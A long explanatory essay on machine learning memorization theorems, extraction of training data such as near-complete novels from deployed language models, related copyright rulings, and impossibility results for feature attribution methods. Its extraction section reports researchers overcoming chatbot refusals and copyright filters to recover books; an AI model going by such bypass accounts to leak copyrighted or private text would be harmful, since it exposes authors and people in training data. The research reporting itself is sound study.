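Language models had reproduced phone numbers and addresses from their training data, so they had memorized much more than labels. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) asked whether accurate learning could require memorizing such details too. Suppose a hospital's records include only one patient with a certain rare disease. A learner can't tell from one record which details are signs of the disease and which are irrelevant, such as the patient's address, so it may have to memorize both to recognize the next case.

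In one of Brown and colleagues' formal tasks, each kind of case fixes a few of d yes-or-no features and leaves the rest to chance, and the learner has to name the kind. With many examples of a kind, the learner could keep only the features that never vary, but with one example it can't tell which features are fixed. Brown and colleagues proved that if a learner trained on n examples gets close enough to the best possible accuracy, the amount of information its model contains about those examples must be proportional to n × d, the total size of the data. This counts only information that would be new to someone who already knew the true distribution exactly, so all of it is irrelevant to the task.

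Their other task is a simplified form of what language models do. Each kind of case has its own string of random bits. A training example shows the beginning of the string, cut off at a random point, and the learner must later predict the next bit after a different cutoff. Any bit might turn out to be the one it needs. If the strings contain no errors, a learner whose error rate on a kind it has seen once is within ε of the lowest possible must store at least

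(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits.

Here (d + 1)/2 is the average length of the example, and h(q) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability q. If ε is 1 percentage point, h(0.02) is about 0.14, so the learner has to store about 86% of the example. When the strings do contain random errors, a nearly optimal learner has to store those too.

Both results hold for every learning method and any amount of computing power, but they depend on the number of examples. When there are as many examples as equally common kinds, about 37% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With enough extra data, almost none are, and a much smaller model can be just as accurate. The proofs also assume that one kind of case reveals nothing about another, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect a weaker result to hold without this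 assumption. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also finds that a learner must memorize when it has only one relevant example with many yes-or-no features.

A model can contain information that an attacker can't extract, so Brown and colleagues tested whether recovery was possible. They trained simple classifiers on artificial data from the first task, then used only the classifiers' outputs to search for inputs that a classifier would assign to a given kind with high confidence. On average, this recovered more than 97% of the bits of the single examples.

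### Removing the memorized pictures

Nobody can measure the frequencies in Feldman's model for real photographs, because nobody knows how to divide photographs into kinds. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory's consequences instead, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Leaving out one picture at a time from a collection of 50,000 would have meant training millions of networks, so they trained a few thousand, each on a random 70% of the pictures. About 70% of the networks were trained on any given picture and 30% were not, and comparing the two groups gave an estimate of the picture's score.

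This method seems fairly reliable. In *SoK*, a review of research on memorization, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) preferred estimates based on retraining to faster approximations, which often correlate poorly with the effect of actually leaving an example out. Feldman and Zhang also found similar sets of memorized pictures when they used different network designs.

About 32% of the training pictures in ImageNet had a score of 0.3 or more. They were a mixture of mislabeled pictures, outliers and unusual but valid ones. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorized pictures were modestly more useful than average. The difference would probably have been larger if the random removal, which took out about a third of the memorized pictures, had left them in.

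The theory also makes a more specific prediction. If networks memorize a picture because it is the only one of its kind, it should help them with the few test pictures of that kind and hardly affect the rest. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorized training picture raised the chance of a right answer on one test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points:

| | Pairs found | Test pictures affected | Affected by only one training picture |
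|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.3% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.9%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.9%) | 1,298 |

MNIST's handwritten digits vary little and each digit has thousands of examples, so from the theory we would expect few pairs there. In most pairs from the other collections, the two pictures looked very similar.

They then retrained networks on CIFAR-100 without the training pictures in these pairs, which made up at most 2% of the training set. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Networks trained on a random 70% of the pictures scored 72.3%, so removing the 2% lowered accuracy more than half as much as removing a random 30%. Accuracy on the test pictures in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall drop.

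This is the best evidence that the theorem describes real photographs, but the measured effect is probably too large. Feldman and Zhang chose the training pictures by their influence on the same test set, and removing those pictures would presumably do less harm on a new test set. The pairs with the strongest influence were also mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, especially in CIFAR-100, and a network used on new photographs would seldom benefit from such matches. However, more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influences, and most of those were not from the same series.

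Removing a picture also removes anything general a network could have learned from it. The removal experiments therefore show that memorized pictures are useful, but not that a network has to memorize them to benefit from them.

### Reducing memorization while keeping the data

Devansh Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that some training techniques made networks worse at fitting random labels without much reducing their accuracy on real ones. They concluded that memorization is not necessary for learning. Feldman objects that nearly all of these networks still fit the real training labels almost perfectly but got at most 78% of test examples right, which by his definition means they were still memorizing a great deal.

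In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress memorization directly. They gave every training picture an extra, random label and attached a small predictor to predict this label from the network's internal description of the picture. Random labels follow no pattern, so the predictor can succeed only if the description identifies individual pictures. For one ImageNet network, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. They then trained networks with a penalty for producing descriptions that let the predictor succeed.

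On ImageNet, the best penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, and lowered training accuracy. On CIFAR-100, even small penalties lowered test accuracy, while training accuracy stayed the same. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorization helps when a dataset has too few examples of some kinds and hurts otherwise. CIFAR-100 has fewer pictures per class than ImageNet, but the two experiments also used different network designs, which might explain the different results.

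The CIFAR-100 result is weaker support for Feldman than it first appears, because the penalty reduced a different kind of memorization from the label memorization in the theorem. The penalty made individual pictures harder to identify from the network's descriptions of them, but average label memorization must have risen, because the gap between training and test accuracy grew.

On ImageNet the gap shrank, so the network memorized fewer labels and became more accurate. This contradicts the claim that more memorization is always better, but not the theorem, which concerns learners close to the best possible accuracy. The network was far from that accuracy, since the best ordinary classifiers score 91% on ImageNet. Some of what it had memorized may have substituted for patterns it could have learned.

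*The Pitfalls of Memorization* describes how this can happen. Suppose most training photographs of cows show grass, and a network learns to call anything on grass a cow. It can then memorize the few cows on beaches, which brings its training error to zero, so training no longer pushes it to learn what a cow looks like. The theorem's assumption fails here because a better rule, learned from the other examples, would have predicted the labels of the exceptions.

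Memorization may also help in ways that Feldman's model leaves out. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proves, in a simplified model, that a learner that memorizes rare features can then make good predictions about new combinations of them.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) complain in their survey of this research, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, that current methods treat unusual but valid examples the same way as errors. They want training to preserve the valid examples and suppress the errors. Feldman's argument explains why this is hard to do from a single example, but a developer may have other information. An expert could check the labels of the plant photographs, and a botanical survey might show which kinds are too rare to matter. With that information, the app could ignore the 495 very rare kinds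 with almost no loss of accuracy.

### What differential privacy costs rare groups

Developers who train models on medical records or private messages often have good reason to prevent memorization. Differential privacy guarantees that no single example affects a model much. Changing one training example can raise the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

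This guarantee limits label memorization. Suppose there are ten equally likely labels, and the other examples reveal nothing about one example's label. A learner that wasn't trained on that example has a 10% chance of getting its label right. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, a private learner that was trained on it has at most a 27% chance on average (10% times e). A learner without the privacy guarantee could get it right every time.

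Feldman used the theorem to calculate how this would affect different groups of people. In each of the three groups below, the kinds of case follow the same long-tailed pattern as before, there are ten labels, and privacy or some other restriction keeps every memorization score to 0.5 or less:

| | Examples | Kinds of case | Lowest possible error | Added error from the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
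| Large group | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Small group | 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| More varied group | 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The same restriction lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the small group as for the large one. A group can also lose more accuracy because its cases are more varied, even if it has just as many examples.

Experiments have mostly confirmed both effects. In results that Feldman cites, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a collection of house-number images. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that the pictures private models got wrong were mostly unusual ones or outliers. In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that private training reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups. Sara Hooker and colleagues later reported a similar pattern in networks compressed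 to save memory, which also limits how much they can memorize.

However, the theorem may not be the main cause of these losses. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) points out that the privacy guarantee weakens exponentially as a group gets larger. With ε at 1, changing 20 examples can change a result's probability by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million, so the guarantee hardly prevents a model from learning what 20 similar people have in common. For a minority with thousands of members, the theorem matters mainly if the group is made up of many small subgroups.

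Another explanation lies in how DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, works. At each step it caps each example's influence on the weights at a fixed limit, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, proved for a simple two-layer network that clipping and noise both hinder the memorization of unusual examples, and that error on the long tail is much higher than overall error. They report that experiments on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10 support these results. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces unequal accuracy to clipping, unequal amounts of data and differences in how strong each group's features are.

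In the 2025 study of adaptive clipping, setting a lower bound on the clipping limit made the method suppress the influence of minority examples less, which improved accuracy for the worst-off class. At least part of the accuracy loss therefore came from the training method rather than privacy itself.

The size of the effect also varies with the data and the task. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) argues that privacy can harm or help fairness, depending on how the groups' data are distributed. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested methods that produce artificial records to replace real ones. Privacy had no visible effect on one simple method, probably because the method's other errors were larger. But when the researchers modelled each group separately, strong privacy made the results worse for the minority.

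It is well established that private training often reduces accuracy more for rare groups than for common ones, but these studies do not measure how much of that loss is unavoidable for any private method. Feldman suggests that developers could even out the loss by giving some groups a weaker privacy guarantee than others. People in small groups would then get more accurate predictions but less protection, and Brown and colleagues note that their unusual records are the ones most likely to be sensitive.

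## Extraction of training data from deployed models

Brown and colleagues recovered memorized details only from simple classifiers trained on artificial data. Other researchers have recovered real documents, including some novels almost in full, from language models that companies released or sold.

### From contact details to whole novels

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked passages they suspected were memorized against its training data. They found hundreds of word-for-word matches. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models (2026)* notes that these included rare and sensitive content. Some of the passages, including people's contact details, each appeared in only one training document.

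Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted text from ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI had not published the training data, so they compared the output with a large collection of web text that probably overlapped with it. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens (words and word fragments), or about 38 words. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters long.

Later researchers recovered much longer texts. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) report that they prompted Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model anyone can download, with a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The model generated a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. The text matched the book by 99.2%, and most of the differences were in formatting or American spelling. The same method produced no close copy of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although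 Meta had trained the model on that book too.

### Books from four commercial models

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether these prevent extraction. In August and September 2025 they tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States, from four models then on sale. They measured success with near-verbatim recall:

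1. Find the runs of words that appear in both the book and the output, in the same order.
2. Join neighbouring runs if only a few differing words separate them.
3. Discard any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Divide the number of matching words that remain by the number of words in the book.

GPT-4.1, for instance, reproduced about 3,200 words of the first Harry Potter book in passages long enough to count, which is 4% of the book. The measure leaves out passages that appear in the wrong order, so it can miss some real extraction. The results for that book were:

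| | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Researchers had to overcome an initial refusal | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and the method failed on all four models for one novel, *The Duchess War*. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and recovered nothing, as expected.

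The table doesn't rank the models, because each figure comes from a single run with settings that Ahmed and colleagues had tuned to recover as much as possible from that model. They had also chosen most of the books because Llama had memorized them, so the results don't apply to the average book. A low figure isn't good evidence that a model hadn't memorized the rest of a book. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but they recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter.

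A small percentage of a book can also be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words.

### How long a match has to be

A model may produce a short phrase from a book because the phrase is predictable, without having memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They gave the model the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it, and checked whether it continued each one word for word.

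With continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of passages it could not have seen, so a test on training data alone would have overstated memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, which turned out to be text from the training data.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models with some additional training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid because it counts matches as short as five words, such as "two cups on the table". The study also pooled 100 outputs for every excerpt, so it looked for matches in roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which could have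 leaked some of the wording, and the study had no control experiment to measure how many matches were false.

Cooper accepts that the same study recovered some genuine passages of several hundred words, but disputes the claim that it recovered nearly a whole book. Cooper published this objection because people considering copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the figure.

Even with a proper control, a model can have memorized a passage that nobody could realistically extract. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

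1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a 10^−21 probability of generating a passage on each attempt, a 95% chance of extracting it at least once requires about 3 × 10^21 attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. That probability can still be evidence of memorization, because the model would normally be far less likely to generate a 50-token passage that was not in its training data.

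Cooper and colleagues compared each book with a newer one by the same author, published after Llama's training cutoff. They removed old quotations from the newer book and counted a passage as memorized only if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than anything left in the newer book. By this test, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts. It had memorized 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, although both were in its training data.

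### What increases extraction and what reduces it

Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that extraction increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the amount of preceding text that the tester supplies. Each relationship is roughly logarithmic, so going from 10 copies of a passage to 100 has about the same effect as going from 1 to 10. Supplying more preceding text makes retained text easier to find but doesn't change what the model has retained.

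These extraction results don't give a reliable figure for how much models memorize overall. Lemley and Cooper cite estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, and point out that each depends on a particular model, dataset and method.

Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates from the training data. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that one widely used collection of web text contained the same 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. Models trained on the deduplicated text produced memorized text about a tenth as often and were at least as accurate. Removing duplicates probably works less well for a famous novel, which may remain in the data in different editions and in quotations on many websites.

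Output filters and refusals can keep memorized text from reaching the user, but they don't remove it from the model. A filter that blocks only exact copies misses a copy with a few changed words. In the January 2026 study, refusals ended all of GPT-4.1's main runs early, and a copyright filter interrupted some runs on Gemini, but many runs on the other models continued for hundreds of requests. The researchers told the companies about the problem in September 2025, and their method still worked on some of the systems 90 days later.

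Differentially private training limits what a model retains from its training data. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a small language model released in 2025, and found no memorized text in the standard 50-token tests. But Google said the model performed only about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covers individual sequences of training text, so it gives much weaker protection to text that appears in many sequences.

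### Whether the models had to memorize

Models often reproduce most readily the text they have seen many times, whereas the theorems of Feldman and of Brown and colleagues concern examples that are the only ones of their kind. Suppose a song lyric appears on 1,000 web pages. Leaving one page out of the training data would hardly affect a model's ability to reproduce the lyric, because 999 copies would remain. The lyric's memorization score, by Feldman's definition, would therefore be close to zero even if anyone could extract it.

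Usynin and colleagues report an argument that this insensitivity to duplicates makes the leave-one-out measure suitable for studying rare data. Researchers have adapted the measure to language models by testing how a model's loss on a text changes when that text is left out of training. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models (2026)* uses extraction instead because it more directly reflects the risk that a deployed model will leak data. Both choices are reasonable, but their results are not directly interchangeable.

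The theorem of Brown and colleagues doesn't cover the lyric either. People reproduce the lyric constantly, so it is part of the true distribution of the data, which the theorem excludes from its count. A model that has memorized the words may well predict web text more accurately, but that is because the lyric is common.

Removing duplicate texts from the training data reduced extraction by about nine tenths with no loss of accuracy, so the models apparently didn't need to memorize most of what they could reproduce. This doesn't refute the theorems, because one copy of each text remained, and a model might still have needed to memorize some of those copies.

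The GPT-2 results are closer to what the theorems describe, since some of the recovered passages came from only one document. But some of those passages appeared many times within that document. More importantly, Carlini and colleagues did not test whether GPT-2 would have been less accurate without the recovered passages. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* also cites work in which, among similar languages, models tended to memorize more from those with less training data. This may be a long-tail effect, in which rare data require more memorization, but it could have other causes.

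Experiments that leave texts out of training provide better support. According to Usynin and colleagues, studies of large text collections, like those of photographs, found many training examples that strongly affected a model's performance on only a few test examples. These results fit Feldman's explanation, but neither set of studies shows that the models had to memorize. VaultGemma's weaker performance is also consistent with models performing worse when they don't memorize, but the noise added in private training may cause some of the loss.

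Llama did not memorize every rare text. Its failure to reproduce *Sandman Slim* could mean that the testers used the wrong method, and the near-absence of memorization of *Killer Instinct* was found in only one test. But Feldman's theorem allows for a model to forget the wording of a seldom-quoted novel, because the model loses little accuracy when it will rarely have to predict that wording again.

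### Whether a model contains a copy

If the law treats a model that can reproduce a work as containing a copy of it, a company may infringe copyright by training or distributing the model, even if no user ever asks for the work. In 2025 and 2026, European courts disagreed about whether such a model contains a copy.

In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The same month, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion about ChatGPT and the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics, sometimes with small changes, in response to simple requests.

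Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court took ChatGPT's reproduction of the lyrics as proof that the model had memorized them, even without seeing the training data. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and doesn't always give the same answer, but the court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model because people could reproduce them from it. It also held that a German exception for text and data mining covers the preparation of training data, but not the copying that takes place in the model during training. The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, but accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who provoked them.

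The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, disclose the related revenue and pay damages. The online case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before a higher court in Munich.

GEMA won another case in the Munich Regional Court in 2026, against the music generator Suno. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported on 31 July that Suno had to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store pictures and music in a compressed, slightly altered form. They found that Suno had infringed copyright by memorizing the songs in the model and by reproducing them in its output.

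American courts have ruled on training but not on whether a model contains a copy of the works it was trained on. In June 2025, two federal judges in California held, in a case against Anthropic and in *Kadrey v. Meta*, that training language models on books could be fair use, an exception to copyright. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in both cases presented no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books.

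More than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI are now pending. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's weights a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to adopt a narrower test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. They find that result unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely one under existing law. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, though he does not currently.

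The theorems would do little to help a company argue that it could not have avoided memorizing the works. The Munich lyrics included well-known songs such as "Atemlos", which a model may have seen many times, and the theorems do not cover such text. Under the test that Lemley and Cooper expect, the result would depend more on how easily users can extract the text. For *The Da Vinci Code*, a court would have to consider the 12.3% that someone could extract from Llama in 100,000 attempts, rather than the 68.5% that the model had memorized, and decide whether extraction that takes 100,000 attempts is straightforward.

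## Impossibility theorems for feature attribution, and tests of the methods

Feature attribution methods try to explain a model's answer, such as the rejection of a loan application, by assigning each input feature a number for its share in the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be no better than guessing at predicting how changing a feature would affect the output.

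### Two ways to divide up a score

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income x₁ and savings x₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = 4x₁ + 6x₁²x₂.

An applicant with the maximum income and savings scores 10. Attribution methods compare this applicant with a baseline, here a person with no income or savings, who scores 0.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from the baseline, swaps in the applicant's features one at a time, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. If income comes first, it adds 4 points and savings then add 6. If savings come first, they add nothing, because the model multiplies them by income. Income then adds 10. The averages are 7 for income and 3 for savings. In practice, SHAP usually compares the applicant with many people instead of one.

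Integrated Gradients changes all the features together, along a straight line from the baseline b to the applicant x, and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature on the way:

attribution of feature j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(b + α(x − b)) dα.

At a fraction α of the way along the line, the slope is 4 + 12α² for income and 6α² for savings. Averaging over the line gives 8 for income and 2 for savings. Both methods attribute to income the 4 points it adds by itself, but they differ in how they divide the other 6 points, which require both features.

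The theorem covers every method with two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients share:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. In the example, 7 + 3 and 8 + 2 both make 10.
- **Linearity.** The attributions of a sum of models add up. The theorem needs this only for models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature's attribution must then be the same as if its own function were the whole model.

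For a model of that kind, the two properties leave only one possible answer:

attribution of feature j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline.

This formula depends on the function's value for the applicant and its values across the baseline, but not on how the function's value changes when the applicant's feature changes a little.

### Same attributions, opposite advice

Suppose three models award the same points for income but treat the number of credit accounts differently. Model A adds 10 points for every account. Model B adds 30 points for each of the first two accounts and subtracts 10 for each further one. Model C gives 60 points to anyone with up to two accounts and also subtracts 10 for each further one. The applicant has four accounts, and the baseline is a person with none:

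| | Points for 0 accounts | 2 accounts | 4 accounts | 5 accounts | Attribution for the applicant's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Model B | 0 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Model C | 60 | 60 | 40 | 30 | −20 |

Models A and B have identical attributions, but opening a fifth account would raise the applicant's score under A and lower it under B. It would lower the score by the same amount under C as under B, even though the attributions for B and C have opposite signs.

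An attribution of zero is no safer to interpret. If model B instead added 20 points for each of the first two accounts and subtracted 20 for each additional one, the attribution would be zero, but a fifth account would lower the applicant's score by 20 points. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues concluded from near-zero Shapley values that some eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' relative risk of death.

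The general proof extends this example:

1. Choose any behaviour for the model near the input, such as rising, falling or staying flat as one feature changes.
2. Outside that neighbourhood, the model can do something else, provided the class of possible models is rich enough. It is rich enough if it contains functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.
3. Some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. Raising or lowering the model there changes the baseline average, and therefore the attribution, by any desired amount.
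4. Every attribution is therefore compatible with every behaviour near the input.

Now suppose someone uses the attributions to guess whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Whatever rule they follow,

lowest chance of being right about a rising model + lowest chance of being right about a falling model ≤ 1.

A coin toss already achieves a total of 1, because it has a 50% chance of being right in each case. The attributions do not determine the model's behaviour.

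The simplest attribution method, the gradient, is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. The gradient is the slope at the input, which is 10 points per account for model A and −10 for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it reliably shows whether a model responds to small enough changes, while complete and linear methods can fail even at this. But the gradient can mislead about larger changes, because the slope may be different further from the input.

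### Tests on trained networks

Real networks might behave better than the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data about subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three were image collections. For 20 examples from each dataset, they raised and lowered one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output.

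They then tested whether attributions could be used to answer two questions. The first was whether raising a feature would increase the model's output more than lowering it would, which matters for recourse, the steps a person can take to change a decision. The second was whether changing the feature would move the output unusually far. This was a simplified test for spurious features, which a model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

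SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients also gave different results depending on the baseline, and the researchers saw no way to know the right one in advance. Three local methods did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets: the gradient, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. On images, every method was close to guessing.

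These results are good evidence that the theorem applies to more than unusual models, at least for small networks and small changes. The image results are weaker evidence because the researchers changed single pixels, and few people need to know the effect of one pixel. The researchers also planted no watermarks, so the second test measured sensitivity to ordinary features.

Feature attributions can be misleading even for a tiny model. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two on-off features. If the first feature is on, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first is off, the output is 1.5 when the second is on and −0.5 when it is off. When both are on, SHAP gives the first feature a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25, although the first alone guarantees the output and switching off the second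 would not change it.

The zero arises because the first feature's effects cancel. Turning it on raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if the second feature is unknown, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if the second is known to be on. Létoffé and colleagues propose applying the Shapley formula to a different quantity, based on whether a set of features guarantees the prediction.

### Asking the model directly

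Anyone who can run the lender's model can find the effect of a fifth account by entering 5 as the number of accounts. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that repeated queries of this kind can answer a well-defined question about spurious features if there is a known limit on how fast the model's output can change.

Suppose a model's output can't change faster than a feature does, and a developer wants to know whether raising that feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more. If it does, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch at least 0.01 long, which is a fifth of the range. A query at a random point in the range then has at least a 20% chance of detecting a difference, and 11 such queries have at least a 91% chance. If the model ignores the feature, no query will detect a difference.

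The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a similar effect more than 90% of the time. A developer can often run that many queries, but a rejected applicant usually has no access to the lender's model.

### Maps that survive a scrambled network

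Researchers had found problems with attribution methods before the theorem. For images, these methods usually produce a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the largest attributions. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any information about the network.

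"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" introduced two checks. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the new maps with the original. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorize, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map barely changes in either check, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

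The gradient passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using one of the network's later layers. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals, failed because its maps did not change however much of the network was scrambled. The results for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The signs of the attributions changed almost as soon as the scrambling began, but a bird in the original picture remained visible in the map. The method multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map retains the shape of the picture even when the slopes are meaningless.

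Failing these checks is strong evidence against a method, but a method that passes has only weak evidence in its favor. The gradient passed, yet it performed close to guessing on images in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports that Yona and Greenfeld found the results depend on the data, so the checks alone can't determine which method is better. Researchers still use them as a minimum standard, for example to test a new type of image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

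*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the criticism to other ways of explaining networks. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis of the scans found apparent responses. The paper lists several techniques that also produce plausible explanations of random networks, and recommends testing every explanation against such a network.

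### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 21 said they often saw methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

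Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure slopes, agreed closely on the tabular data. So did Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed, as expected if one pair measures the effect of a small change and the other measures a contribution relative to a baseline. Disagreement also depends on the choice of features. When the features were large regions of a picture, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.90.

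In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses about how they resolve such conflicts, participants either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

Attributions from a single method can also change when developers retrain a model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their theorem concerns correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. If one of two equally good models relies more on income and the other relies more on the ratio, no single ranking of the two features can be faithful to both. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting a tie when the order is unclear.

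This is a serious problem for anyone using a model to learn whether income or debt matters more in the world. It is less serious for explaining a single decision, because the two models do work differently and only one of them made the decision. Caraker and colleagues call a lender's stated reason a coin flip if it depends on the random numbers used in training, but that reason may still describe the deployed model correctly.

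### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), but the legal duty remains.

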